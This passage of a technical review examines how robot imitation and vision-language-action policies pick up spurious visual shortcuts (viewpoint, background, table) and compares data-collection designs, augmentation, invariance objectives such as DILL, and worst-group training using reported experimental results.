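The diagonal has the same fault as the two-bag experiment and needs no fewer changes than the L or the stair. Choosing between the L and the stair is harder. The L has lower mutual information, but three of its tables only ever hold one object, so a policy can ignore the instruction there without making any training error. The stair has this weakness at only one table, and one further change, adding object 1 on table 4, removes it. Every table then has two objects and every object appears on two tables, with a normalised mutual information of 0.5.

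In a simulated pick-and-place task, the L, stair and diagonal designs generally did better than random combinations with the same number of demonstrations. On a physical robot, a policy trained with such a design succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of new combinations, compared with 22 of 90 for a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without variation. Both policies were also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing robot dataset. Without that dataset, a policy trained on the varied demonstrations succeeded in only 28 of the 90 tests. In entirely new environments, the success rates were 77.5% with varied demonstrations and BridgeData V2, 27.5% with varied demonstrations alone, and 2.5% with unvaried demonstrations and BridgeData V2.

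These results are good evidence that policies can combine familiar factors in new ways, but not that a partial design prevents shortcuts. Even the diagonal, in which each value of one factor identifies the value of the other, did well in the simulation. The robot had the same kind of task in every scene, so a familiar table could not trigger a different task. When a table can trigger a different task, as with the spoon and the Coke can, the diagonal is the worst of these plans.

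The number of changes is also only a rough measure of effort, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If the four tables are in different buildings, the L design may take the least work, because the team can vary the objects in one building and take a single object to the others.

A team that can collect a few hundred more demonstrations must also decide which factor to vary in them. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes measuring how success changes with the amount of data that varies a given factor, then fitting a curve and extrapolating it to estimate where new demonstrations would help most. It considers eight factors: table texture, lighting, camera pose, distracting objects, background, table height, object pose and the robot's starting pose. The physical tests used roughly 15 trials per policy. Ten successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success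 rate from 38% to 88%, so curves fitted to such results may identify a factor with a very large effect but can't reliably rank factors with similar effects.

### Linking recordings that already exist

A team that inherits separate datasets can't plan a grid, but it can add recordings that connect them. Xing and colleagues tried this on a physical arm with a set-up like the two-bag experiment, pairing each of two camera viewpoints with a different object. They added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, recorded from both viewpoints. They also tried using software to generate the missing view of each existing picture. After fine-tuning π0 on each dataset, they tested it with the original pairing of viewpoint and object swapped.

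| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success in swapped conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The group ran ten trials per condition in its related experiments. If these success rates also come from ten trials in each of two swapped conditions, Fisher's exact test implies that chance would produce a gap as large as that between 20% and 75% about 0.1% of the time. The probability is about 5% for the gap between 20% and 55%, and about 32% for the gap between 55% and 75%. The linking data almost certainly helped, but there are too few trials to show that linking data work better than synthetic views.

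The correlation between object and viewpoint became weaker but did not disappear. Before the addition, each viewpoint identified the object, so the normalised mutual information was 1. Take the new data as four equal sets, with the third object making up two of them. The uncertainty about the object is then 1.5 bits and the uncertainty about the viewpoint is 1 bit. Four equally likely combinations have a joint uncertainty of 2 bits, so

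$$I=1.5+1-2=0.5,\qquad \bar I=\frac{2\times0.5}{1.5+1}=0.4.$$

A policy could still fit all of this data perfectly with a shortcut, by fetching the paper when the instruction mentions it and otherwise fetching whichever of the two original objects belongs to the viewpoint. But the linking data made it impossible to fit the training data from the viewpoint alone, because each viewpoint now goes with two equally likely objects. Once the network has to use the instruction for the paper, using it for all three objects may be easier to learn than a mixed rule that uses the instruction for the paper and the viewpoint for the other two. That would explain the shortcut degree of 0, but nobody has tested the explanation, and a different network might learn the mixed rule.

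The amount of linking data also matters. If this data makes up a share $s$ of the demonstrations, split equally between the viewpoints, the mutual information is $1-s$ bits. With a share of 10%, the normalised value would still be 0.76.

Recording a missing combination is more efficient when the original objects are still available. With three equal sets, recording one of the original objects from the other viewpoint would reduce the normalised value to 0.27. A shared third task is more useful for laboratories that no longer have each other's objects or the original rooms. Open X-Embodiment's sub-datasets share very few tasks, so a handful of standard tasks recorded in every laboratory would create many links. An experiment with two viewpoints cannot show how many would be enough.

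Teams can also delete recordings or give them less weight, as when CUPID filtered the bookshelf demonstrations. Xing and colleagues mention policies that used only 11 heavily filtered parts of Open X-Embodiment, and other work that improved results by shifting weight from fragmented parts to more cohesive ones. Deletion helps only if the data contain some examples that go against the correlation. For example, no selection from the original two-object recordings would have separated the objects from the viewpoints.

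### Moving objects between pictures

Software can edit recorded images to create missing combinations of cues, a technique researchers call data augmentation. These edits usually leave the robot's recorded movements unchanged, so an edit is useful only if those movements are still correct for the edited image.

To swap objects, Xing and colleagues used a segmentation program to cut the target objects out of the first picture of every recording and collect them in a library. For each picture in a demonstration, the program found and erased the object named in the instruction, and an image generator filled the gap with background. The program pasted a different object in its place and put the original elsewhere in the scene as a distractor. The instruction has to name the new object, or the robot would learn to pair the old name with the wrong object.

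They tested this with a banana and a watermelon on a physical arm. All twenty banana demonstrations used the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and all twenty watermelon demonstrations used the right camera and no tablecloth. Only one fruit was in the scene during training, but both were present in the test. Object swapping reduced π0's shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also lowered the shortcut degree in SIMPLER, where the policy had followed the scene in every trial. The group reported no success rates for this method, because cutting out objects and filling gaps precisely is difficult across different robots and backgrounds. The results therefore show that the arm went for the correct fruit more often, but not how often it completed the task.

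Swapping the object deals with more cues at once than changing the background. A watermelon placed in the banana's scene appears with that scene's camera, tablecloth and lighting, along with any cue that nobody has listed. Replacing only the tablecloth would leave the camera angle as a cue, and the network could come to rely on it more. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 image-classification paper, built a collection of car pictures with several shortcuts at once and found that reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another.

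But a swap can also make the recorded movement wrong. A gripper opened wide enough for a banana may be too narrow for a watermelon, and a mug needs a different grasp from a bowl. Unless someone also corrects the movement, swaps are safest between objects of similar size and shape.

### Generating viewpoints and backgrounds

Xing and colleagues created the synthetic viewpoints in the linking experiment with ZeroNVS, a model that takes one picture and generates the same scene from another angle. They converted every left view into a right view and vice versa. The recorded movements stay correct only if they use coordinates fixed to the robot's base.

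With equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, each object appears equally often from both viewpoints, so the mutual information between object and viewpoint is zero. Yet the shortcut degree was 0.15, compared with 0 for the linking data, which left a correlation of 0.4. The difference may be chance, but it may also come from differences between real and generated pictures. All the real left views showed one object's task, and all the generated left views showed the other's. If generated pictures have slightly blurred edges, a network can combine blur and viewpoint to identify the task. On the robot, every picture is real, so the network would again be identifying the task by viewpoint, which was the original shortcut. A team could guard against this by also passing the original views through the generator, so that blur occurs equally often with every combination of object and viewpoint.

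In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used a similar procedure to give photographs generated backgrounds. One program draws a box around the object, and another marks its exact pixels. An image generator then replaces everything else according to a short description such as "lake" or "forest". The researchers made four versions of each training picture and kept the original label.

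One of their tests used Waterbirds, a collection in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Ordinary training gave 70.8% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Giving extra weight to the combinations that the network got wrong most raised this to 91.6%. Using the same weighting with generated backgrounds gave 89.6%, so the new pictures brought no visible benefit. Adding a further stage, which trained the network to compute similar features for the same bird in front of different backgrounds, raised accuracy to 92.5%. The group concludes that adding generated pictures is not enough.

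Generated backgrounds have to meet stricter requirements when the training data is for a robot rather than a classifier. An edited picture of a bird only has to match its label, but an edited robot image also has to match the demonstrated movement. If the generator lowers the table edge or paints a box in the arm's path, the movement no longer fits the scene. The new background must also stay the same from frame to frame and be consistent across cameras.

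Adding generated pictures makes the training data more varied but can also introduce more errors, so *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* treats the mixture of real and generated recordings as a choice that needs care. A team can compare several proportions by running the same swap test on the policies trained on each.

*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues) extends Open X-Embodiment with large-scale augmented robot data to help policies transfer between different arms and grippers. The type of arm is one of the cues that can identify a sub-dataset, so showing the same task with several arms could also weaken that shortcut, though the table and the room would stay the same. Xing and colleagues have not shown that their own edits work on the full collection, and they consider the computation required and image errors serious obstacles at that scale.

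### Random scenes in a simulator

A simulator avoids many editing errors because it can render the whole scene again with a new table, lamp or camera. Choosing these properties at random for training is called domain randomisation. *SPOC* (2024) used a generator that builds entire houses by sampling a floor plan, adding doors and windows, placing large objects, and then adding decorations and lights.

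The random draw has to be repeated for each demonstration within a task. With two tasks and four equally likely table colours, a program that draws one colour per task will give the tasks different colours three times out of four, and the colour then identifies the task in all the training data. If the program instead draws a colour for each demonstration, with ten demonstrations per task, the colour is extremely unlikely to identify the task in all of them.

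Random rendering removes only the correlations that involve the properties it varies. The houses in *SPOC* come from 14 layout specifications with set frequencies, so a policy could still learn how rooms are usually arranged, even when the decorations vary. Some of these patterns also hold in real houses and are worth learning, but others exist only in the generator.

*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object Goal Navigation* (2024) used a simulator to create a correlation deliberately. A robot had to find objects in houses where all rooms of one type had the same wall, floor and ceiling colours, so it could look for the colour of a bedroom instead of a bed. Objects of the same type looked identical in all the houses, and each house contained exactly one of each target object, so when the researchers changed the wall colours, nothing else could explain a drop in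 performance. A team could use the same setup to test whether random colours in training remove the shortcut before relying on this method for a physical robot.

Mixing simulated and real recordings can introduce a new cue. If the simulated recordings cover some tasks and the real ones cover others, whether a recording looks simulated identifies which group its task belongs to. Recording a few tasks in both forms would link the groups, just as the third object linked the two viewpoints.

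### Are more environments enough?

Another approach is to record training data in so many places that no single table or lamp can be a reliable cue. The main evidence for this comes from *π0.5* (2025), in which Physical Intelligence tested its own policy in homes that were absent from the training data. Performance rose steadily with the number of training environments. After about 100, it came close to that of a policy that had also trained on data from the test homes.

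This means that the disadvantage of an unfamiliar home had become small, not that the robot rarely failed. The result also depends on the rest of the training data. Besides about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots like those in the test, π0.5 learned from data from other types of robot, spoken coaching, and pictures and text from the web. The number 100 is not a general threshold either, since π0.5 mostly failed in RoboColosseum's varied scenes, which involved different robots and tasks.

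In another experiment, the company removed parts of the training data and asked the robot to put specific unfamiliar objects in a drawer. The instruction-following rate is the share of cases in which the robot's behaviour matched the instruction.

| Training data | Following rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 80% | 74% |
| Without the laboratory data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
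| Without the non-mobile robots' recordings in many other homes | 33% | 31% |

Without the recordings from other homes, the robot mostly failed to follow the instruction. It succeeded nearly as often as it followed the instruction, so removing the recordings seems to have impaired its choice of object rather than its handling. This would be expected if varied homes weaken visual shortcuts. But removing the recordings also reduced the total amount of data and the number of objects the policy had seen, and Physical Intelligence did not run a swap test, so the robot may simply have failed to recognise the objects. The recordings from other homes made a larger difference in these figures than the web data, although the company emphasises the web data's contribution to handling unfamiliar objects.

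A simple calculation shows why the number of environments can matter. Suppose a team records two tasks in different homes, and each home has a light or a dark counter with equal probability. With $n$ homes per task, the probability that the counter's shade separates the tasks perfectly is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2n}.$$

The probability that a given property separates the tasks by chance is 50% with one home per task and about two in a million with ten. But a camera image contains a great many such properties. Among a million independent ones, about two would still, on average, separate the tasks by chance, although they might not be easy for a network to learn.

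The calculation assumes that chance determines which homes go with which task. If the team records one task only in kitchens and the other only in offices, the type of room will still predict the task, however many kitchens and offices the team adds. For the same reason, adding viewpoints harmed MiniVLA when each task had its own set of viewpoints.

Recording every task in every home is better still. If 100 homes each contribute the same ten tasks equally often, the home gives no information about the task. If each home contributes only one of the ten tasks, and each task occurs in ten homes, the home identifies the task and the normalised mutual information between them is two-thirds. A policy would then have to memorise 100 homes to exploit the correlation fully, which is harder than memorising ten, but this shortcut would still give the right task on every training example.

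Broad recordings of people may help as well, as they did with Helix 2.5, though not necessarily by weakening shortcuts.

### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

When a person corrects a robot's mistake by hand, the correction can also contain a spurious correlation. When someone pushes an arm away from a laptop, the push also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The robot could learn to make any of these other changes instead of learning to avoid the laptop.

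In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person changes the scene until the motion is acceptable. Only the laptop's position has changed, so the arm's path and posture can't explain why the person now approves.

The method learns a cost that tells a motion planner which places to avoid, rather than a complete policy. Training uses a series of states that runs from bad to acceptable, and the learned cost should fall along the series. In the version that worked best, a small network $g$ gives each object $o$ a score based on $r_o(x)$, which describes the object's type, its properties and its position relative to the gripper. The method combines the scores as

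$$\phi(x)=\text{softplus}\left(\tau\log\sum_o e^{g(r_o(x))/\tau}\right),$$

and then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The function softplus keeps the value positive, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The expression in the brackets is close to the highest score of any object. If the laptop scores 2 and a cup scores 0, it is about 2.01, so the laptop determines the cost almost alone. Because the network receives relative positions, moving the laptop to the left affects its score in the same way as moving the gripper to the right.

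In the most relevant simulation, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When the training data contained only corrections of the arm, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. After edits that moved the laptop away, the version described above learned a nearly correct cost that followed the laptop to a new place. Two versions that had to work out the spatial relations themselves learned to avoid too large an area. An older method, whose input described the scene less fully, still failed to connect the cost with the laptop. A well-chosen edit therefore helps only if the model's input and design let it represent the difference.

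Ngui and colleagues also taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They used both corrections made with an open cup and examples in which a closed cup made no difference. The two versions that learned spatial relations themselves had almost no error with the closed cup, so they did better than in the laptop test.

The researchers made all the edits themselves, and the models received object positions and hand-labelled types instead of camera images. No one has tested whether ordinary users would choose equally informative edits. A similar approach for a camera-based policy trained by imitation would be to replace the mat or move an irrelevant object, repeat a demonstrated movement, and record new images alongside the movement. Unlike images with generated backgrounds, these would have correct shadows and be consistent across cameras.

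## Training a representation to ignore nuisance factors

Training on varied images does not force a network to ignore what varies in them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* describes a VLA that was trained on a large collection of recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting, then fine-tuned on tasks that each had its own range of camera angles. The model succeeded in 2% of trials in the swap test.

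The methods in this section put the requirement into the training objective. Most of them add to the ordinary imitation loss a term that concerns the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before it chooses an action:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{extra}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the added term counts. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network keeps relying on the shortcut, and if it is too large, the network may discard information that the task needs.

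### Matching views of the same state

In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) observe that a robot can learn about viewpoint, lighting and clutter from static scenes. A person can record such a scene from many sides, and a simulator can render thousands more without realistic physics. These images don't include robot actions, so they are much easier to collect than demonstrations.

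The method compares pairs of images. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the vectors that the network computes for them. Each pair adds

$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\ \text{ if the state is the same,}\qquad \max\left(0,\ 0.5-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\right)\ \text{ if it differs.}$$

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to views of the same scene and different vectors to different scenes. For example, if the vectors for two views of one scene have a squared distance of 0.25, the pair adds 0.25 to the loss, and training pulls the vectors together. Two different scenes at the same distance also add 0.25, but training pushes their vectors apart until the squared distance reaches 0.5. Without the loss term for different scenes, the network could reach zero loss by giving every image the same vector.

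In demonstrations, two images count as the same state if they come from the same recording and almost the same moment. All other pairs count as different, even when two recordings show the robot and the objects in nearly the same places. This could teach the network false distinctions. In one reported example, however, the trained network found a close match in another recording, with the pen and the gripper in similar positions.

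Two further losses train the network to predict how the camera moved between two views and where the important objects are in the image. The contrastive loss applies to the output of a small network on top of the image encoder, so the encoder can keep the viewpoint, which the policy needs to compute a movement, while the small network discards it. If the contrastive loss applied directly to the encoder's output, it would conflict with the camera loss, because the camera's movement can't be predicted from identical vectors for the two views.

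The researchers tested the method on two physical arms with tasks such as putting a pen in a cup. They used 200 demonstrations per task, moving the cameras after every ten. They also used static recordings of 50 real scenes, with about 200 images each. Under new viewpoints, lighting and clutter, the success rate was about 40% higher than with ordinary imitation learning, apparently in percentage points. It was 18% higher than with demonstrations augmented by image generators, which could produce views rotated by about 30 degrees but failed at more extreme angles.

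Adding the real static images to the simulated ones improved performance by about 7 percentage points. Each method had 20 physical trials, so this is a difference of one or two trials and could easily be chance. A 40-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

A further comparison, using about 2,000 recordings from DROID, gives better evidence that the training objective matters and not just the extra images. Adding the recordings to the imitation data gave success rates of 20 to 30% from new viewpoints, while training on them with the invariance losses gave 60% on one task and 70% on another. The camera and object losses contributed much of the benefit, since leaving them out lowered success by 25 points from new viewpoints and by 32.5 points with clutter. Using these two losses without the contrastive loss gave only 10 to 15% success.

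Viewpoint still demands a lot of data. Going from 100 static environments to 10,000 raised success from new viewpoints only from 27% to 43%.

Contrastive training can also make a representation depend more on the cue it is meant to remove. When a batch mixes images from several datasets, the network can often tell two states apart most easily by recognising which dataset each came from. Yang, Finn and Sadigh therefore draw half of every batch from a single task, which forces the network to use smaller differences, such as the position of the gripper. Their tests used new visual conditions rather than swapping the surroundings of different tasks, so they measure how well the policy handles unfamiliar images, but not whether it chooses the task by its surroundings.

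### DILL: separating the task from its surroundings

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* addresses the choice of task directly with a method called Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL). DILL trains a task encoder to represent what is happening in a short video clip and a domain encoder to represent how the clip looks.

A program first alters recorded clips by changing the viewpoint, the background and lighting, the camera's colour response and noise, or the image quality. It applies the same change to every frame of a clip. The task encoder then learns from pairs of different alterations of the same clip, while the domain encoder learns from pairs of different clips with the same alteration.

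Both encoders use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For a batch of $B$ pairs with vectors $z_i$ and $z_i^+$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau}}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between different similarities. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner from the batch. With four pairs and $\tau=0.1$, a similarity of 0.9 to the right partner and 0.1 to the other three gives a probability of 99.9% and a loss near zero. If all four similarities are equal, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. The wrong partners include clips from other moments of the same recording, so the task encoder cannot succeed by recognising only which task is under way.

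Both encoders can still store the same information, so DILL joins the task and domain vectors into one and adds a loss that pushes its distribution towards a standard Gaussian, whose components are independent. If the match were perfect, the task vector would contain no information about the domain vector. In practice, the loss uses a limited number of random directions and small batches, so the separation is only approximate.

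The researchers trained the encoders once, on about 158,000 recordings from two simulated collections and the Bridge and RT-1 parts of Open X-Embodiment, then froze them and used them to train a policy. The policy predicts the task vector of the next few frames from the current image and the instruction, and the InfoNCE loss compares this prediction with the task encoder's output for the real future frames. The policy also computes a vector for the present scene, which the separation loss pushes to be independent of the domain vector. Only the predicted task vector and the scene vector reach the part of the network that outputs movements. The encoders aren't used while the robot is running, so DILL adds only 0.3 milliseconds to a prediction that takes about 70.

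DILL learns by predicting the future because this requires information about objects and the progress of the task, which is also needed for control. But a future image shows the same tablecloth from the same camera angle as the present one, so predicting the whole image would also reward encoding these nuisance factors. DILL therefore predicts only the task vector.

### DILL in the swap test

The evaluation used the LIBERO test that Xing and colleagues designed. In training, five tasks appeared only from a range of viewpoints on the left and five only from a range on the right, and the test swapped the sides. The table also includes results for viewpoints midway between the two ranges.

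| Policy | Success, trained pairing | Success, midway view | Success, swapped | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base VLA | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Base VLA with the altered recordings | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| The same, predicting ordinary video features of the future | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without the separated present vector | 60% | 44% | 44% | 0.06 |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
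| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

DILL almost eliminated the shortcut, even though the LIBERO demonstrations still paired each task with only one side. The network could not have learned from those demonstrations alone that viewpoint is a nuisance factor; it learned this from the altered recordings, which showed the same clip from several viewpoints. The second row shows that training on these recordings without the objective was not enough.

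Without future prediction, which gives the method its name, the method had the lowest shortcut degree and did slightly better in the swapped conditions, so something else removed the shortcut. It did worse on the trained pairings, at 50% compared with 66% for the full method, so future prediction seems to help the robot carry out the task once it has chosen the right one.

Physical trials on a UR5e arm gave consistent results. The trials paired instructions about red targets with the left camera and instructions about blue targets with the right camera, then swapped the cameras. The base VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of cases and went for the target previously paired with the camera in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of cases, a version that used the present task vector instead of the future one followed it in 83.3%, and neither ever went for the target previously paired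 with the camera.

Three other physical tasks used new visual conditions. These included types of change that were part of the encoders' training, such as a new viewpoint or background, and types that were not, such as moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter in front of the camera.

| Policy | Unchanged | Familiar kinds of change | New kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base VLA | 84.1% | 48.3% | 64.0% |
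| DILL with the present task vector | 88.9% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| DILL | 88.9% | 83.8% | 82.0% |

DILL outscored the base VLA by 35.5 points under familiar kinds of change and by 18 points under new kinds, so about half the benefit carried over. The gain shrank even though DILL's own scores on the familiar and new kinds were nearly equal, because the base VLA scored higher on the new kinds. The advantage of predicting the future is about 5 points in both cases, no larger than the margins of error on the individual scores.

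### A narrower lead on LIBERO-Plus

DILL averaged 69.1% on the four visual factors of LIBERO-Plus, 11.4 points above OpenVLA-OFT, the best competitor in its comparison. That comparison included only policies without a wrist camera, and OpenVLA-OFT is much less sensitive to a moved camera when it also has a wrist camera.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Average of the four |
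|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Base VLA with the altered recordings | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's lead comes from the camera and noise tests. Without the camera column, OpenVLA-OFT would average 73.4% and DILL 69.4%. With new backgrounds, OpenVLA-OFT kept almost all of its success and was 23.6 points ahead. On these figures, OpenVLA-OFT is the better choice for a robot with a fixed camera and changing backgrounds. The comparison between the last two rows is more favourable to DILL, because both policies used the same base model and the same altered recordings. In that comparison, DILL's objective nearly doubled the average success rate without reducing success in unchanged scenes.

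DILL did poorly on the three non-visual factors, succeeding in 21.4% of trials with new starting poses, 55.1% with new layouts and 2.9% with reworded instructions. Its total for all seven factors was 50.8%, compared with 55.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, but the two totals were not calculated the same way. DILL's is a plain average of its seven scores. The plain average for OpenVLA-OFT is 58.5%, which puts DILL 7.7 points behind.

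The 2.9% score with reworded instructions is the most worrying figure. OpenVLA-OFT scored 70.5% with the same rewordings, but it can do many LIBERO tasks without any instruction, so new wording hardly matters to it. A policy that no longer infers its task from the scene depends more on the instruction, and this one evidently learned the exact wording instead of the meaning. The objective may not be the cause, since no rewording score is reported for the base VLA. Anyone who uses DILL should add varied instructions to the training data and test them separately.

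### Objectives that compare environments

DILL and Invariance Co-training require someone to specify which changes are nuisances and supply images that show them. Other objectives need only a label for the environment where each demonstration was recorded.

Invariant risk minimization is the best-known of these, but its record in imitation learning is poor. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, added its practical penalty to four imitation methods. In three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, they added misleading inputs, which were copies of real state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test. In a fourth task, an Atari game, they tilted the picture 10 degrees to the left or right in training and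 kept it upright in the test. The penalty generally did not improve performance and made training less stable.

The group also tested the methods on hospital records by predicting whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. An added variable matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, but 80% in the test. The penalty changed the accuracy of the four methods by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points. Two training environments may have been too few for the penalty to work, because in the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues the environments must outnumber the misleading features.

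Splitting the data into more environments can leave too few examples in each one to estimate how a feature relates to the correct action. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a robot-imitation study in which every combination of person, object and scene counted as its own environment, so each environment contained a single example. A team has to group its recordings coarsely enough to measure the relation within each group, but finely enough for the nuisance factors to differ between groups.

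Bica and colleagues' method reached 85.5% accuracy on the hospital records, compared with 79.4% for the best ordinary method. It includes an adversarial loss, in which a classifier is trained to predict an example's environment from its representation, while the encoder learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. This amounts to requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment, so it has the same weakness as that requirement. Suppose the cup stands on the left in 90% of the demonstrations from kitchen A and 50% of those from kitchen B. A classifier using only the cup's side can identify the kitchen correctly 70% of the time, and the encoder would have to hide the cup's position to reduce that to 50%.

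### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't ask for an invariant representation. It minimises the error in whichever group of data the policy currently handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ R_i(\theta),$$

where $R_i$ is the average error in group $i$. According to *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), this protects a model against mixtures of the conditions in its training data, whereas invariant learning tries to extrapolate beyond them. The same work searched for the hardest environment that was still consistent with the training data in a coloured-digit problem. Worst-group training had a much higher error there than the usual benchmarks suggest.

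The choice of groups determines whether the method removes a shortcut. In the invented kitchens, the tablecloth's colour indicates the correct side 90% of the time in one and 85% in the other, while the cup's estimated position does so 80% of the time in both. If each kitchen is a group, colour has a worst-group accuracy of 85% and position 80%, so the method picks colour. If each combination of side and colour is a group, colour is always wrong in the groups with the unusual pairing, while position is still right 80% of the time, so the method picks position. This second grouping requires labels for the tablecloths' colours and data that includes the unusual pairings.

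Robot data add a further complication because some recordings are harder to imitate than others. In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) give the example of one domain so noisy that no policy can bring its loss below 0.90, and another where the loss is 0.60 but could fall to 0.20. Worst-group training concentrates on the noisy domain, where the loss cannot fall any further. They therefore subtract the loss of a reference model already trained on the evenly mixed data. If the reference model's losses are 0.90 and 0.50, the excess is 0 in the noisy domain and 0.10 in the learnable one, so weight moves to the learnable domain. They also add a term that keeps the weights from collapsing onto a single domain.

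They tested this with 9,500 recordings from seven domains of Open X-Embodiment and evaluated the policies on physical robots.

| Way of weighting the domains | Average success | Success in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Plain worst-group training | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Excess loss | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| Excess loss without the term against collapse | 73.8% | 48.7% |

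Worst-group training can therefore work on robots, but this experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the domains are types of robot and task, not backgrounds or viewpoints, and it did not include a swap test. Improving the weakest domains may also have lowered success in others. Sima and colleagues list success rates for five of the seven domains, and the averages imply that the other two fell from about 80% to 75% between the first row and the third, though the uncertainty in the averages is nearly as large as that drop.

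Ordinary training has long been hard for this family of methods to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found this in a 2020 comparison on image classification, in which they tuned every method with the same care. *MixMax* (2024) describes methods for worst-group training as compute-intensive and unstable, and cites later evidence that simply balancing the data sometimes gives better worst-group results.

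DILL and Invariance Co-training outperformed ordinary training on the same images, probably because they use more information. A pair of images of one scene from two angles directly shows which differences the network should ignore, whereas with environment labels the network has to infer this from small statistical differences. But each method's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and nobody has yet repeated them with equal tuning for all methods.

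### Moving in a local frame

Another approach changes the coordinate frame of the policy's movements instead of changing the image encoder. In the room's coordinates, pulling a drawer open by 10 centimetres might be (−10, 0, 0) if the drawer faces the robot and (0, −10, 0) if it faces sideways. In a frame whose first axis points out of the drawer, both movements are (10, 0, 0).

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, let the network choose such a frame at every step. From the image and the instruction, it predicts a rotation $R$ and a movement in the rotated frame, then converts the movement back:

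$$\Delta x=R\,\Delta x_{\text{local}}.$$

The method builds the local movement by blending a small set of learned basic movements. Training compares only the converted movement with the demonstration, so the method needs no additional images or labels. A smoothness loss penalizes abrupt turns of the frame between steps.

On LIBERO-Plus, the policy succeeded in 69.7% of trials with camera changes and 66.0% with new starting poses, while OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera reached 59.7% and 37.2%. The gain is most convincing for starting poses, where the next-best policy scored 50.3%. For camera changes, π0-FAST was only 3.3 points behind. This makes sense because a new starting pose changes the direction of the required movement, and a local frame can compensate for that change. When only the camera moves, the correct rotation stays the same, but the network has to infer it from an unfamiliar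 image. The method doesn't guarantee that it will, unlike a network that is equivariant by design.

The experiments also don't isolate the frame's effect on robustness. The researchers removed parts of the method only in unchanged LIBERO scenes, where the frame alone raised success from 93.8% to 94.7% and the complete method reached 97.7%. On a physical robot, the policy placed all four test tubes in a rack in 38% of trials, compared with 18% for π0.5, but this tested long tasks, not changed cameras.

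### When a penalty removes too much

Over-suppression occurs when a training penalty removes information that the task needs along with the nuisance. The adversarial loss that hides the cup's position is one example. Altering images can also destroy relevant information. If a training program blurs half the pictures of medicine bottles and trains the network to treat the blurred and sharp versions as equivalent, the network learns to ignore the print on the labels. Over-suppression can also affect a robot with several tasks, since an encoder that ignores the colour of table mats will fail when someone asks the robot to put the cup on the blue mat.

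DILL's developers warn that strong invariance may lower a policy's best performance in familiar conditions. Such a drop can have more than one cause. In the swap-test experiment, the base VLA with altered recordings succeeded in 82% of trials with the trained pairing, and DILL succeeded in 66%. Some of this 16-point gap may come from losing a helpful shortcut, since the base VLA could use the viewpoint to narrow down the task, which is legitimate as long as the pairing holds. The rest may come from losing information about the objects.

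To tell these apart, a team can train the same policy on the same data with and without the penalty, then compare the two versions where the cue doesn't help, such as in swapped conditions. If the penalty lowers the shortcut degree but success stays low, the team can check the recorded runs to see what went wrong. If the arm heads for the correct object but misses it, the representation may have lost precise information about position. In the swapped conditions, DILL had a shortcut degree of 0.05 and a success rate of 58%, so more than a third of its trials failed for reasons other than the shortcut.

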